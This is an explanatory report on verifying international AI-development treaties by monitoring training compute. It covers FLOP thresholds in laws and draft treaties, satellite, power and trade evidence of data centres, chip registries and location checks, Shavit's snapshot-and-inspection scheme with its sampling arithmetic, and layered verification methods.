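# Verifying international AI agreements with compute monitoring: what large training runs can and cannot reveal to outside observers

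## What would a treaty on AI development check, and why start with computing power?

Under an international treaty on AI development, states would limit or supervise the building of the most capable AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several such treaties since 2023. In most drafts, the parties cap the size of the computations used to train new AI models, and a national or international body monitors the specialised chips that do the training. The precedent is nuclear arms control, in which inspectors count missiles and keep cameras on nuclear sites. How well this design would work depends on how much AI progress requires large computations and how much outsiders can learn about them.

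Any such treaty faces the assurance dilemma, in which two rivals may both be better off with a limit, but neither will accept it without a way of knowing that the other complies. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts an interview in which JD Vance, the US vice president, was asked whether the United States would pause work on the most advanced AI if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

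In this report, monitoring means collecting information, such as satellite images of a building site, electricity readings, company reports and logs from chips. Verification means using that information to establish that a state is keeping its commitments, firmly enough that a suspicious rival would be justified in believing it. Enforcement is whatever the parties do to prevent, stop or punish a violation, from a formal complaint to sanctions or force. Each can fail separately. An image may show that a data centre is drawing full power without showing what its chips are computing, and a proven violation changes little if no party will act on it.

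### How developers build a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The largest models have trillions of parameters. Training sets their values. A program feeds the model data, compares the model's output with the output it should have produced, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and moves it slightly that way. The program repeats these steps an enormous number of times. One continuous process of this kind is called a training run.

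Training usually happens in stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge general collection of writing. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers, or let it practise on problems and reinforce the attempts that succeed. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference, and does not change its parameters.

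All of this is arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions. One arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A chip's capacity is the number of operations it can perform each second. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, after the H100, a chip that the American firm Nvidia designs for AI work. Sixteen H100-equivalents means any collection of chips with the combined capacity of sixteen H100s.

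Computing power (compute), algorithms (the training methods and the model's design) and data determine how capable an AI model is. Each can partly substitute for the others. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a limit on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms, so their draft treaty also restricts some research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation which holds that building AI much smarter than humans with present methods would probably lead to human extinction.

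### Why compute

Proposals for verifying AI agreements seldom start by checking models for dangerous capabilities, even when those capabilities are the concern. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why. Many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify even for their developers, and current techniques for examining a model's internals cannot reliably establish them for outsiders. Data and algorithms are no easier to verify, because people can copy and share them with almost no effort.

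Frontier models, the most capable of their day, cannot be trained without large amounts of compute. By the Board's figures, the compute used to train them has doubled about every six months for a decade, a roughly millionfold increase. Compute takes the physical form of racks of chips in buildings with heavy power connections, so inspectors can count it. A state can also withhold it, which makes it useful for enforcement as well as checking.

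Few firms make advanced AI chips, which also means a treaty body would have few factories to monitor. According to the Board, one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The machines that print the finest circuits come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article in Mint by members of a research group, reports that ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for its mirrors, and that each machine travels in containers spread over 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

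This last advantage may not be permanent, and it covers only chips not yet made. Chinese firms are building their own supply. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that they were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but he was also defending American export controls at the time. For chips already in use, Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number outside monitoring, even if they become a small share of the world's total. Their treaty would have to find these existing chips, which is much harder than monitoring a factory.

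Renting is another gap, because a developer can buy time on chips in a foreign data centre without owning or importing any. UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers* describes a planned US rule under which exporters would need licences to supply foreign data centres that can offer computing to Chinese customers, above a capacity of about 750 H100s. That threshold is based on the capacity on offer, however customers use it, while treaty proposals are mostly based on the number of operations in a single run. A monitoring body would need to know both.

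The concentration of chip-making also supports a more drastic proposal, a "hardwired pause" of about ten years, which more than two dozen researchers put forward in October 2026. Two of them describe it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips specialised for inference. The monitoring body would then check what kinds of chips exist rather than what chips are doing. Existing chips that can train frontier models would remain a danger until their owners retired them.

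Not everyone thinks compute is the right quantity to limit. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that he named no initial figure. Perplexity measures the model itself, whereas compute is only a loose guide to what a model can do. But measuring perplexity requires running the model on an agreed text, so a rival state would need access to the model or would have to trust whoever ran the test. Using compute leaves traces whether or not the developer cooperates.

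### From operations to chips

A threshold in FLOP means little until one knows how many chips it takes to reach it. The conversion is a division:

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of capacity in use × seconds)

Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If an H100 can perform 0.99 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and the run gets 40% of that speed, each chip performs 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second. Over 90 days, or 7.776 × 10^6 seconds, that comes to about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP per chip. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 32,500 chips, and one of 10^24 FLOP needs about 325. Eight chips, the number in one standard server, can finish a run of 10^21 FLOP in under four days.

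The assumptions about chip use and training time matter less than the exponents. At 50% use, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate training costs, the run would need 26,000 chips instead of 32,500. A developer could also use half as many chips and train for twice as long.

The range explains why authors who agree on monitoring compute can disagree about what it would achieve. The Mint article concedes that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect. It bases its case on the largest training runs, where going well beyond current frontier models would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years.

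### The thresholds

Laws used compute thresholds before any treaty did. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose developers have extra duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models above 10^26 operations to disclose safety information. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order had required reporting at the same level, but Donald Trump rescinded it on returning to office (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*).

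Treaty proposals tend to set lower thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals from 2023 onward and found thresholds from 10^21 FLOP, in a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25, from the campaign group PauseAI. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty and a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for certifying whole jurisdictions fall in between. The table compares these with the laws and MIRI's draft, and gives the number of H100s needed to reach each threshold in 90 days under the assumptions above.

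| Rule or proposal | Status | Threshold in FLOP | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | law, 2025 | 10^26 | 32,500 |
| Biden executive order | rescinded, 2025 | 10^26 | 32,500 |
| EU AI Act | law, 2024 | 10^25 | 3,250 |
| PauseAI | proposal | 10^25 | 3,250 |
| Trager and colleagues | proposal | 10^24 | 325 |
| MIRI, ban on all training | proposal | 10^24 | 325 |
| MIRI, ban on post-training | proposal | 10^23 | 32 |
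| Bilge | proposal | 10^23 | 32 |
| MIRI, approval and monitoring | proposal | 10^22 | 3 |
| Miotti and Wasil | proposal | 10^21 | less than 1 |

Different compute thresholds trigger different rules. Crossing 10^25 FLOP in Europe brings paperwork and safety duties. Bilge would hand development above 10^23 FLOP to a joint international laboratory and ban it above 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues also record a dispute over whether the total should include only pre-training or also post-training and inference. If only pre-training counts, a developer could stay under a threshold by moving work to the later stages.

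No author expects the thresholds to last, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds as a regulatory tool, suggest a review every couple of months.

### What MIRI's draft would require

The MIRI draft of November 2025 is the most detailed of these texts, with fifteen articles and a commentary. The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council that decides by unanimity, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the monitoring. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the text, a developer training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would send the technical body its code, its data and a FLOP estimate, and would need approval from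 both American and Chinese inspectors on site. The body could call for data at set checkpoints and pause a run that concerned it. Developers would need no permission below 10^22 FLOP.

Post-training has its own, stricter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Ordinary use of existing models would continue.

A second set of rules would require states to move every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. This goes well beyond registration, because owners could no longer keep such clusters in private buildings of their choosing. The threshold is far above the capacity of home computers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

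Scher and colleagues defend the low thresholds by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and that setting them too high would do far more harm than setting them too low. But the ban would prohibit training runs of a size that is already common. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, which are four and five times the limit. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP.

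The draft's hardware rule does more to enforce the outright ban at 10^24 FLOP than to enforce the lower training limits. On the same assumptions as before, 16 H100s, which the draft lets a laboratory keep outside any monitored facility, would need about five years to reach the ban. But they would reach the 10^23 ceiling on post-training in six months and the 10^22 monitoring threshold in 18 days. The technical body would therefore need some other way to detect violations of the lower limits on those chips.

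### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, no publicly known binding international agreement limits training compute or provides for checking it. The closest are the EU's AI Act, which binds its member states but regulates a single market, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but sets no limit on training.

The United States and China are holding talks on AI, but not on a treaty governing its development. At a Washington summit in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. In Shenzhen in November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge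 of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. MIRI's proposed path to a treaty sets up secure channels between officials early, before notices of major training runs and well before limits, so the incident channel is a small step along that path.

Limits themselves have little support among top leaders. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying America must stay ahead of China, and the executive who had proposed pacing AI development conceded that a verifiable US-Chinese limit may not be achievable (Hsiao, 2026, *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*). Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future (The Straits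 Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

Others are trying wider forums. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in the Security Council on 24 November for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI, with independent oversight. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 countries will sign at their summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: human control over AI systems, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. They do not cap training or set rules for chips. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting.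 Independent checks could eventually include verifying compute, but Britain has not proposed that, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

Trager, whose certification proposal appears in the table, sees little hope for now of a binding deal on the pace of AI development. *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an article published in *Foreign Affairs* in December, argues instead for a new international body to set AI standards, along the lines of those in global finance.

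According to the think tank Chatham House, the deadlock persists because Washington sees no gain in binding its own industry by treaty when it could regulate at home if it wished, and Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Beijing's objection matters for what a treaty should check, because counting chips or measuring a building's power supply reveals far less than inspecting the weights. A state can also gather some of that evidence about a rival without asking. Inspections under MIRI's draft would be much more intrusive, covering code and training data for every run above 10^22 FLOP.

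## What can outsiders see of a large training run without being let in?

In arms control, national technical means are ways of observing another state without its permission, such as by satellite. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for checking compliance with an AI treaty. Five are national technical means: remote sensing from satellites and aircraft, electricity monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three others require a state to admit inspectors to its data centres, chip factories or AI companies. The remaining two would require manufacturers to make chips that report their location or any unauthorised use.

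An unauthorised data centre is much easier to detect from outside than an unauthorised training run inside a permitted one. Buildings, heat, electricity use, shipments and payments can all show that somebody has the means for a large run, roughly where they are, and roughly how long they have had them.

### The building and its cooling

Anyone who can buy satellite images can watch a large AI data centre being built. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometres, according to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of such sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its staff start their search for sites with news reports, company announcements and social media. In one case, they read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they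 resembled an Amazon site in Indiana.

Observers can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory by the combination of cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are good enough to date the clearing of the land and the construction of the buildings. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less.

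Those fans matter because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, which has to leave the building. Epoch's staff estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

power of the computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. A count of seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, gave an estimated capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit document converts to almost exactly the same figure.

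Most estimates are rougher. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 100 MW would usually have between about 70 and 140 MW. Product specifications suggest that errors of up to a factor of two are possible. Chip counts are even less certain, because Epoch seldom knows which chips a site contains and infers the type from what the owner was acquiring about three months before the site opened.

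The method also depends on recognising the cooling equipment. Epoch's staff at first mistook the air-cooled condensers of a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less viable as developers pack more power into each building.

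As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The rest may still be visible to outsiders, because Epoch gives priority to the largest sites, works mainly from public sources, and has mostly American entries. An intelligence service with its own satellites should do better. But Epoch warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant share of the total.

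American sites are probably easier for a rival to study than Chinese ones. In the United States, data center operators usually need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and local authorities often publish the applications, some of which include blueprints and the number of planned buildings. Other countries publish less, and Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings. A treaty that relied on public evidence would therefore expose the United States more than China.

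Heat can also show whether a site is working. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask, and Epoch's staff sometimes use thermal images from drones to tell when a data centre has started up. A state can refuse drones access to its airspace, but satellites don't need that access. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states declare about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

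For AI, the rival parties would also have to agree on how to interpret satellite images. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch's published method does not set out in detail how to analyse the images.

### Electricity

An electricity company knows how much power each customer uses and when. To get this information, an outside state would need the company's cooperation, its own measuring devices on the grid, or spies. Wasil and colleagues argue that analysts with a good measurement of the energy reaching a data centre could estimate roughly how many FLOP it had performed, but that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

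AI data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, lists other facilities with the same pattern, including cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories. The United States alone has 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 MW. The study also cites an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. A 10 MW load would put a building on a list of suspects, and an analyst would then need images or an inspection to learn what the building was.

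Outsiders can see a data centre's power supply more easily than its meter readings. Scher and colleagues note that even public satellite images show the power lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need amounts of power comparable to a large data centre. They think it unlikely that buried lines feed any large data centre today. A site with its own power plant could avoid the grid, but its operator would then need to explain the plant.

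### Purchases, shipments and money

Customs officers and trade analysts can look for countries receiving more chips than their declared data centres need. The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme already does similar work for American defence equipment, checking buyers before and after delivery.

Trade records have already exposed some diverted chips. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, combined these records with corporate data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, enough to buy about 430 H100s at the 2025 price of some $31,000 each.

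The actual smuggling was far larger. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative journalism document nearly 300,000 of these. Trade records can reveal a smuggling route but miss most of the chips that pass through such routes, and they don't cover chips that a country makes for itself.

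Payments could also reveal large training sites. Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already report suspected money laundering. Payments for the largest sites would be hard to miss. Epoch AI's cost model allows $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction and land. At the same rate, a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million, and 325 H100s, which could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, would cost about $12 million. A $12 million payment would hardly stand out, especially if it went through a shell company, and a government paying from its own budget might not need a commercial bank.

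### Why capacity does not show use

A building with 100 MW of cooling and a matching electricity supply can hold about 100,000 H100 chips. It looks the same whether those chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running scientific simulations. Epoch AI defines the sites it tracks as places that companies may use for experiments, training or serving models. It also often cannot tell who is using a site, because AI companies rent space from cloud providers under agreements whose details are often secret.

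Knowing that most of a site serves customers would not help much either. On the assumptions used earlier for converting FLOP to chips, 100,000 H100s could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. A twelfth of them could therefore complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which California's disclosure rules apply, in the same time. Outside observers would see no change in the building if its operator switched that many chips from serving customers to training.

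Timing is uncertain for the same reason. Satellite images may show when a building got its roof, and thermal images may show when it started up, but a training run can begin at any time after that. Evidence about planned sites is available earlier but is less reliable. For example, work on the second phase of Microsoft's Wisconsin site paused in January 2025.

A site's capacity is useful evidence because it limits how much computing the site could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that monitors first locate the chips, then rule out facilities that could not support a large run, and finally check that the remaining ones are not carrying one out. Outside evidence can help with the first two steps, but telling training from inference in the last step generally requires access to the site or its equipment.

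### How small a site could stay hidden

All of this concerns sites whose operators make little effort to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten studied at what size the outward signs disappear and found a sharp change around 10,000 H100-equivalents, or about 10 MW. The table gives their descriptions of sites of three sizes and the FLOP each could perform in 90 days under the earlier assumptions.

| Site in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | FLOP in 90 days |
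|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-metre container | 3 × 10^23 |

About 2,000 square metres is enough to house 10,000 chips, and cooling equipment is conspicuous at a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

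The figure of 10,000 comes mainly from one test, by Joshua Clymer, of a program that finds data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a small number, and Koopmanschap and Barten caution that observers may find smaller sites with more effort or secret methods. Amazon's buildings without visible fans suggest that the limit could be higher in some cases.

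Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Wasil and colleagues mention underground sites and hidden cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten also use chip sales to estimate a rough ceiling. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips produced to a company. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could be no bigger than that, and would almost certainly be much smaller, since the missing chips are unlikely to be in one place.

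How much this matters depends on the treaty's threshold. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could pass the EU's 10^25 FLOP in a month and 10^26 in under ten months. A site with 100 could reach the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft in the same time, and could look like an air-conditioned shipping container. Satellites could help verify a 10^26 threshold reasonably well if violators were in a hurry, but they would be of little use in finding a small secret site that broke the draft's lower limits.

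### Counting and locating the chips

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings. Monitors could record each new chip when it leaves the factory and then confirm that it stays where its owner says it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories cannot make frontier AI chips today and probably will not be able to in the coming years. If monitors controlled all new production, they would have to search only for chips made before the treaty began.

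To find hidden data centres, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip makers, server manufacturers and distributors. Foreign inspectors could check samples of these records. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government programmes probably bought their chips through a traceable channel at some point. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, would also use documents from suppliers of other specialised data-centre components, which could reveal a site whose chip purchases left no clear record.

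Smuggling makes sales records less useful. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about a third of China's AI compute, which implies a total of roughly two million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about a proposed US-Chinese agreement, reports that the agreement's designers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect the parties to locate 98.5% of existing chips. For China, the remaining 1.5% would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 90 days. The designers calculate that a hidden project of this relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the parties located only 90% of chips, the hidden stock would be more than six times as large.

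A registry also needs a way to check that chips have not moved. Inspectors could count them and install cameras using existing technology, but they would need to enter the site. Each chip could instead answer signals from servers in known places. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. This would reveal only the chip's general location, which a state may find easier to accept than a visit. The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is the secret key a chip uses to prove its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

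The United States is close to requiring something like this for exports. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials can tell whether buyers have diverted them to countries such as China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (ZDNet Korea, *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*, 2026). The Senate put a companion version in its annual defence bill, according to a law firm's overview on Mondaq (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to approve its inclusion in the final defence package, Maggie Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, which it has done every year for half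 a century.

The Act may not lead to location signals, however. The committee's version let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and gave it up to a year to impose them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows when auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman has no legal training, but this is a practical objection and would apply equally to a treaty.

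Industry has disagreed about whether the chips can report their location. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for US government audits. This makes it hard to argue that tracking is technically impossible, though a system that works for paying customers might not withstand a government determined to defeat it.

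The Act has a more basic limitation as a model for a treaty. It would help the United States track American chips abroad, but it would not help China monitor data centres in Texas or help the United States track chips made by Huawei. A treaty registry would have to cover both countries' domestic stocks, including smuggled chips, which China would have to admit to having.

Such a registry would be needed even if satellites could find every large building. Robi Rahman of MIRI found in 2026 that a large training run spread over many small sites could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. He recommends tracking chips, setting up whistleblower programmes and limiting the amount of hardware that owners can keep unregistered.

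## What can inspectors establish inside a known data centre?

Even a complete registry of chips and their locations would not show what the chips had been doing. A visit alone would not show this either, because an inspector can learn almost nothing about a running server's calculations without special tools. The operator of a declared site can help by keeping records, accepting measuring equipment and answering questions, but it may lie, and it has secrets that a rival state would like to have.

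Inspectors need to know whether the operator's account of its computing is both true and complete. An operator could document 95% of its computing honestly and use the rest for a forbidden training run.

### Shavit's scheme

Most later proposals build on the design in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chinchilla is a language model that took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Shavit assumes an operator that wants to cheat but will do so only if it can still appear to comply.

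During a large training run, each chip holds a piece of the model's weights in its memory. Under the scheme, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the work at random moments and copy that piece to the operator's own storage. The firmware would also calculate a hash of the piece, a short string of digits that in practice no other data would produce, and store the hash where the operator cannot change it. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in false weights just beforehand.

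The operator would also keep a record of each training run, with the settings, the data in the order used, and complete copies of the weights at regular intervals.

Inspectors would then pick chips at random from the registry. They would check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The operator would have to produce the part of the model's weights that matches each hash, and the record of the training that produced it.

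Finally, the inspectors would test the record by repeating parts of the run, since repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. They would choose a few pairs of consecutive copies of the weights, train from the earlier copy in each pair on the recorded data, and check whether the result was close to the later copy. Shavit expected small hardware differences to make repetitions of the same training drift apart, so the inspectors could not require an exact match. If the record passed, they would know how much compute and what data the run had used, and they could test the finished model.

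The last step is the weakest, because an operator might invent a record that leads to the same weights but hides the forbidden data or the true length of the run. Researchers had already developed similar checks to help developers prove they owned a model, and others had found ways to fool those checks. A treaty violator would be harder to catch than a model thief, because it knows the true record and may be willing to use more compute on the forgery than on the run itself. Shavit left finding a secure method as an open problem.

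He suggested some defences. The firmware could store a hash of the training plan and data before the run started, when the operator could not yet know which weights the chip would save. This works poorly for reinforcement learning, which developers now use for much of their post-training, because the model generates much of its own training data during the run. A rule that every run must start from weights generated by a known random procedure would stop an operator from presenting one long run as several short ones.

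A data centre may also use chips for work other than training, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no simple way to tell such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt from monitoring, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that the operator let them monitor.

### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip, because one piece of evidence is enough to expose a run. Suppose that a fraction f of the chips took part in a forbidden run, and that inspectors examine n chips chosen at random. The probability of finding at least one is:

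P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If an operator misused a fraction f of its chips and inspectors sample n chips at random, the probability that they miss every misused chip is (1 − f)^n. For example, if the operator misused 1% of its chips, a sample of 300 would miss them all with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of chips, so 300 samples work as well for a million chips as for 50,000, provided the operator misused 1% of them in both cases.

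The result assumes that the list of chips is complete, that the operator cannot predict or influence which chips are chosen, and that every misused chip carries evidence the inspectors recognise. If only a fraction d of the misused chips carry such evidence, f in the formula becomes f × d, as in Shavit's fuller version. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and the inspection period is 30 days, about 95% of the misused chips would have saved at least one.

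Treaties set their limits in FLOP, however, so the more chips a site has, the smaller the fraction a run of a given size occupies. On the assumptions used earlier for converting FLOP to chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 325 H100s for 90 days. That is about 0.3% of a site with 100,000 chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 920 chips for the same 95% chance of finding one used in the run. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts under MIRI's draft, takes three chips, and inspectors would have to sample about 63,000 of the 100,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

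Shavit made a similar estimate for the whole world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 samples a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of samples is inversely proportional to the threshold, so MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take about 2,300 inspectors. Even then, Shavit's method guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot from the first, permitted part of a run doesn't prove a violation.

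### Six sources of evidence

Shavit's design relies heavily on the chip's firmware, and a state with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its security. Shavit hoped that inspectors would find the physical damage afterwards. To avoid depending on any single mechanism, Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent "layers" in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself for AI work that uses thousands of chips over several months.

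The first layer is security features built into the chips. These could reveal the most about how an operator uses the chips, but they require trust in the manufacturer, and owners might have to replace chips whose security is too weak. For the second layer, inspectors would attach devices called network taps to the cables between chips to copy the data passing through. They could add taps to existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

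The third layer uses sensors such as power meters to estimate all the computing that a cluster did. Inspectors re-run a sample of the declared work to see whether it was genuine, then check that the declared work adds up to the total. If the operator's records account for only 90% of the computing, the operator has to explain the rest. The operator could cheat by declaring deliberately slow programs, which would make the honest work seem to need more chips than it does. Inspectors would therefore need a good estimate of how fast each declared program could have run.

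The last three layers depend on people. States could set up protected channels for whistleblowers, interview staff, and use their intelligence services. A large training run involves many engineers, and a state that hides one has to rely on all of them to keep quiet. Nobody knows how reliable these methods are, especially in a country where talking to foreign inspectors could be treated as treason.

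### Telling training from inference

The bookkeeping would be much easier if inspectors could tell from a chip's behaviour whether it was training a model or running one. They might be able to, because training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. Training produces an output and then calculates how every weight should change, and the second step takes about twice as much computing as the first.

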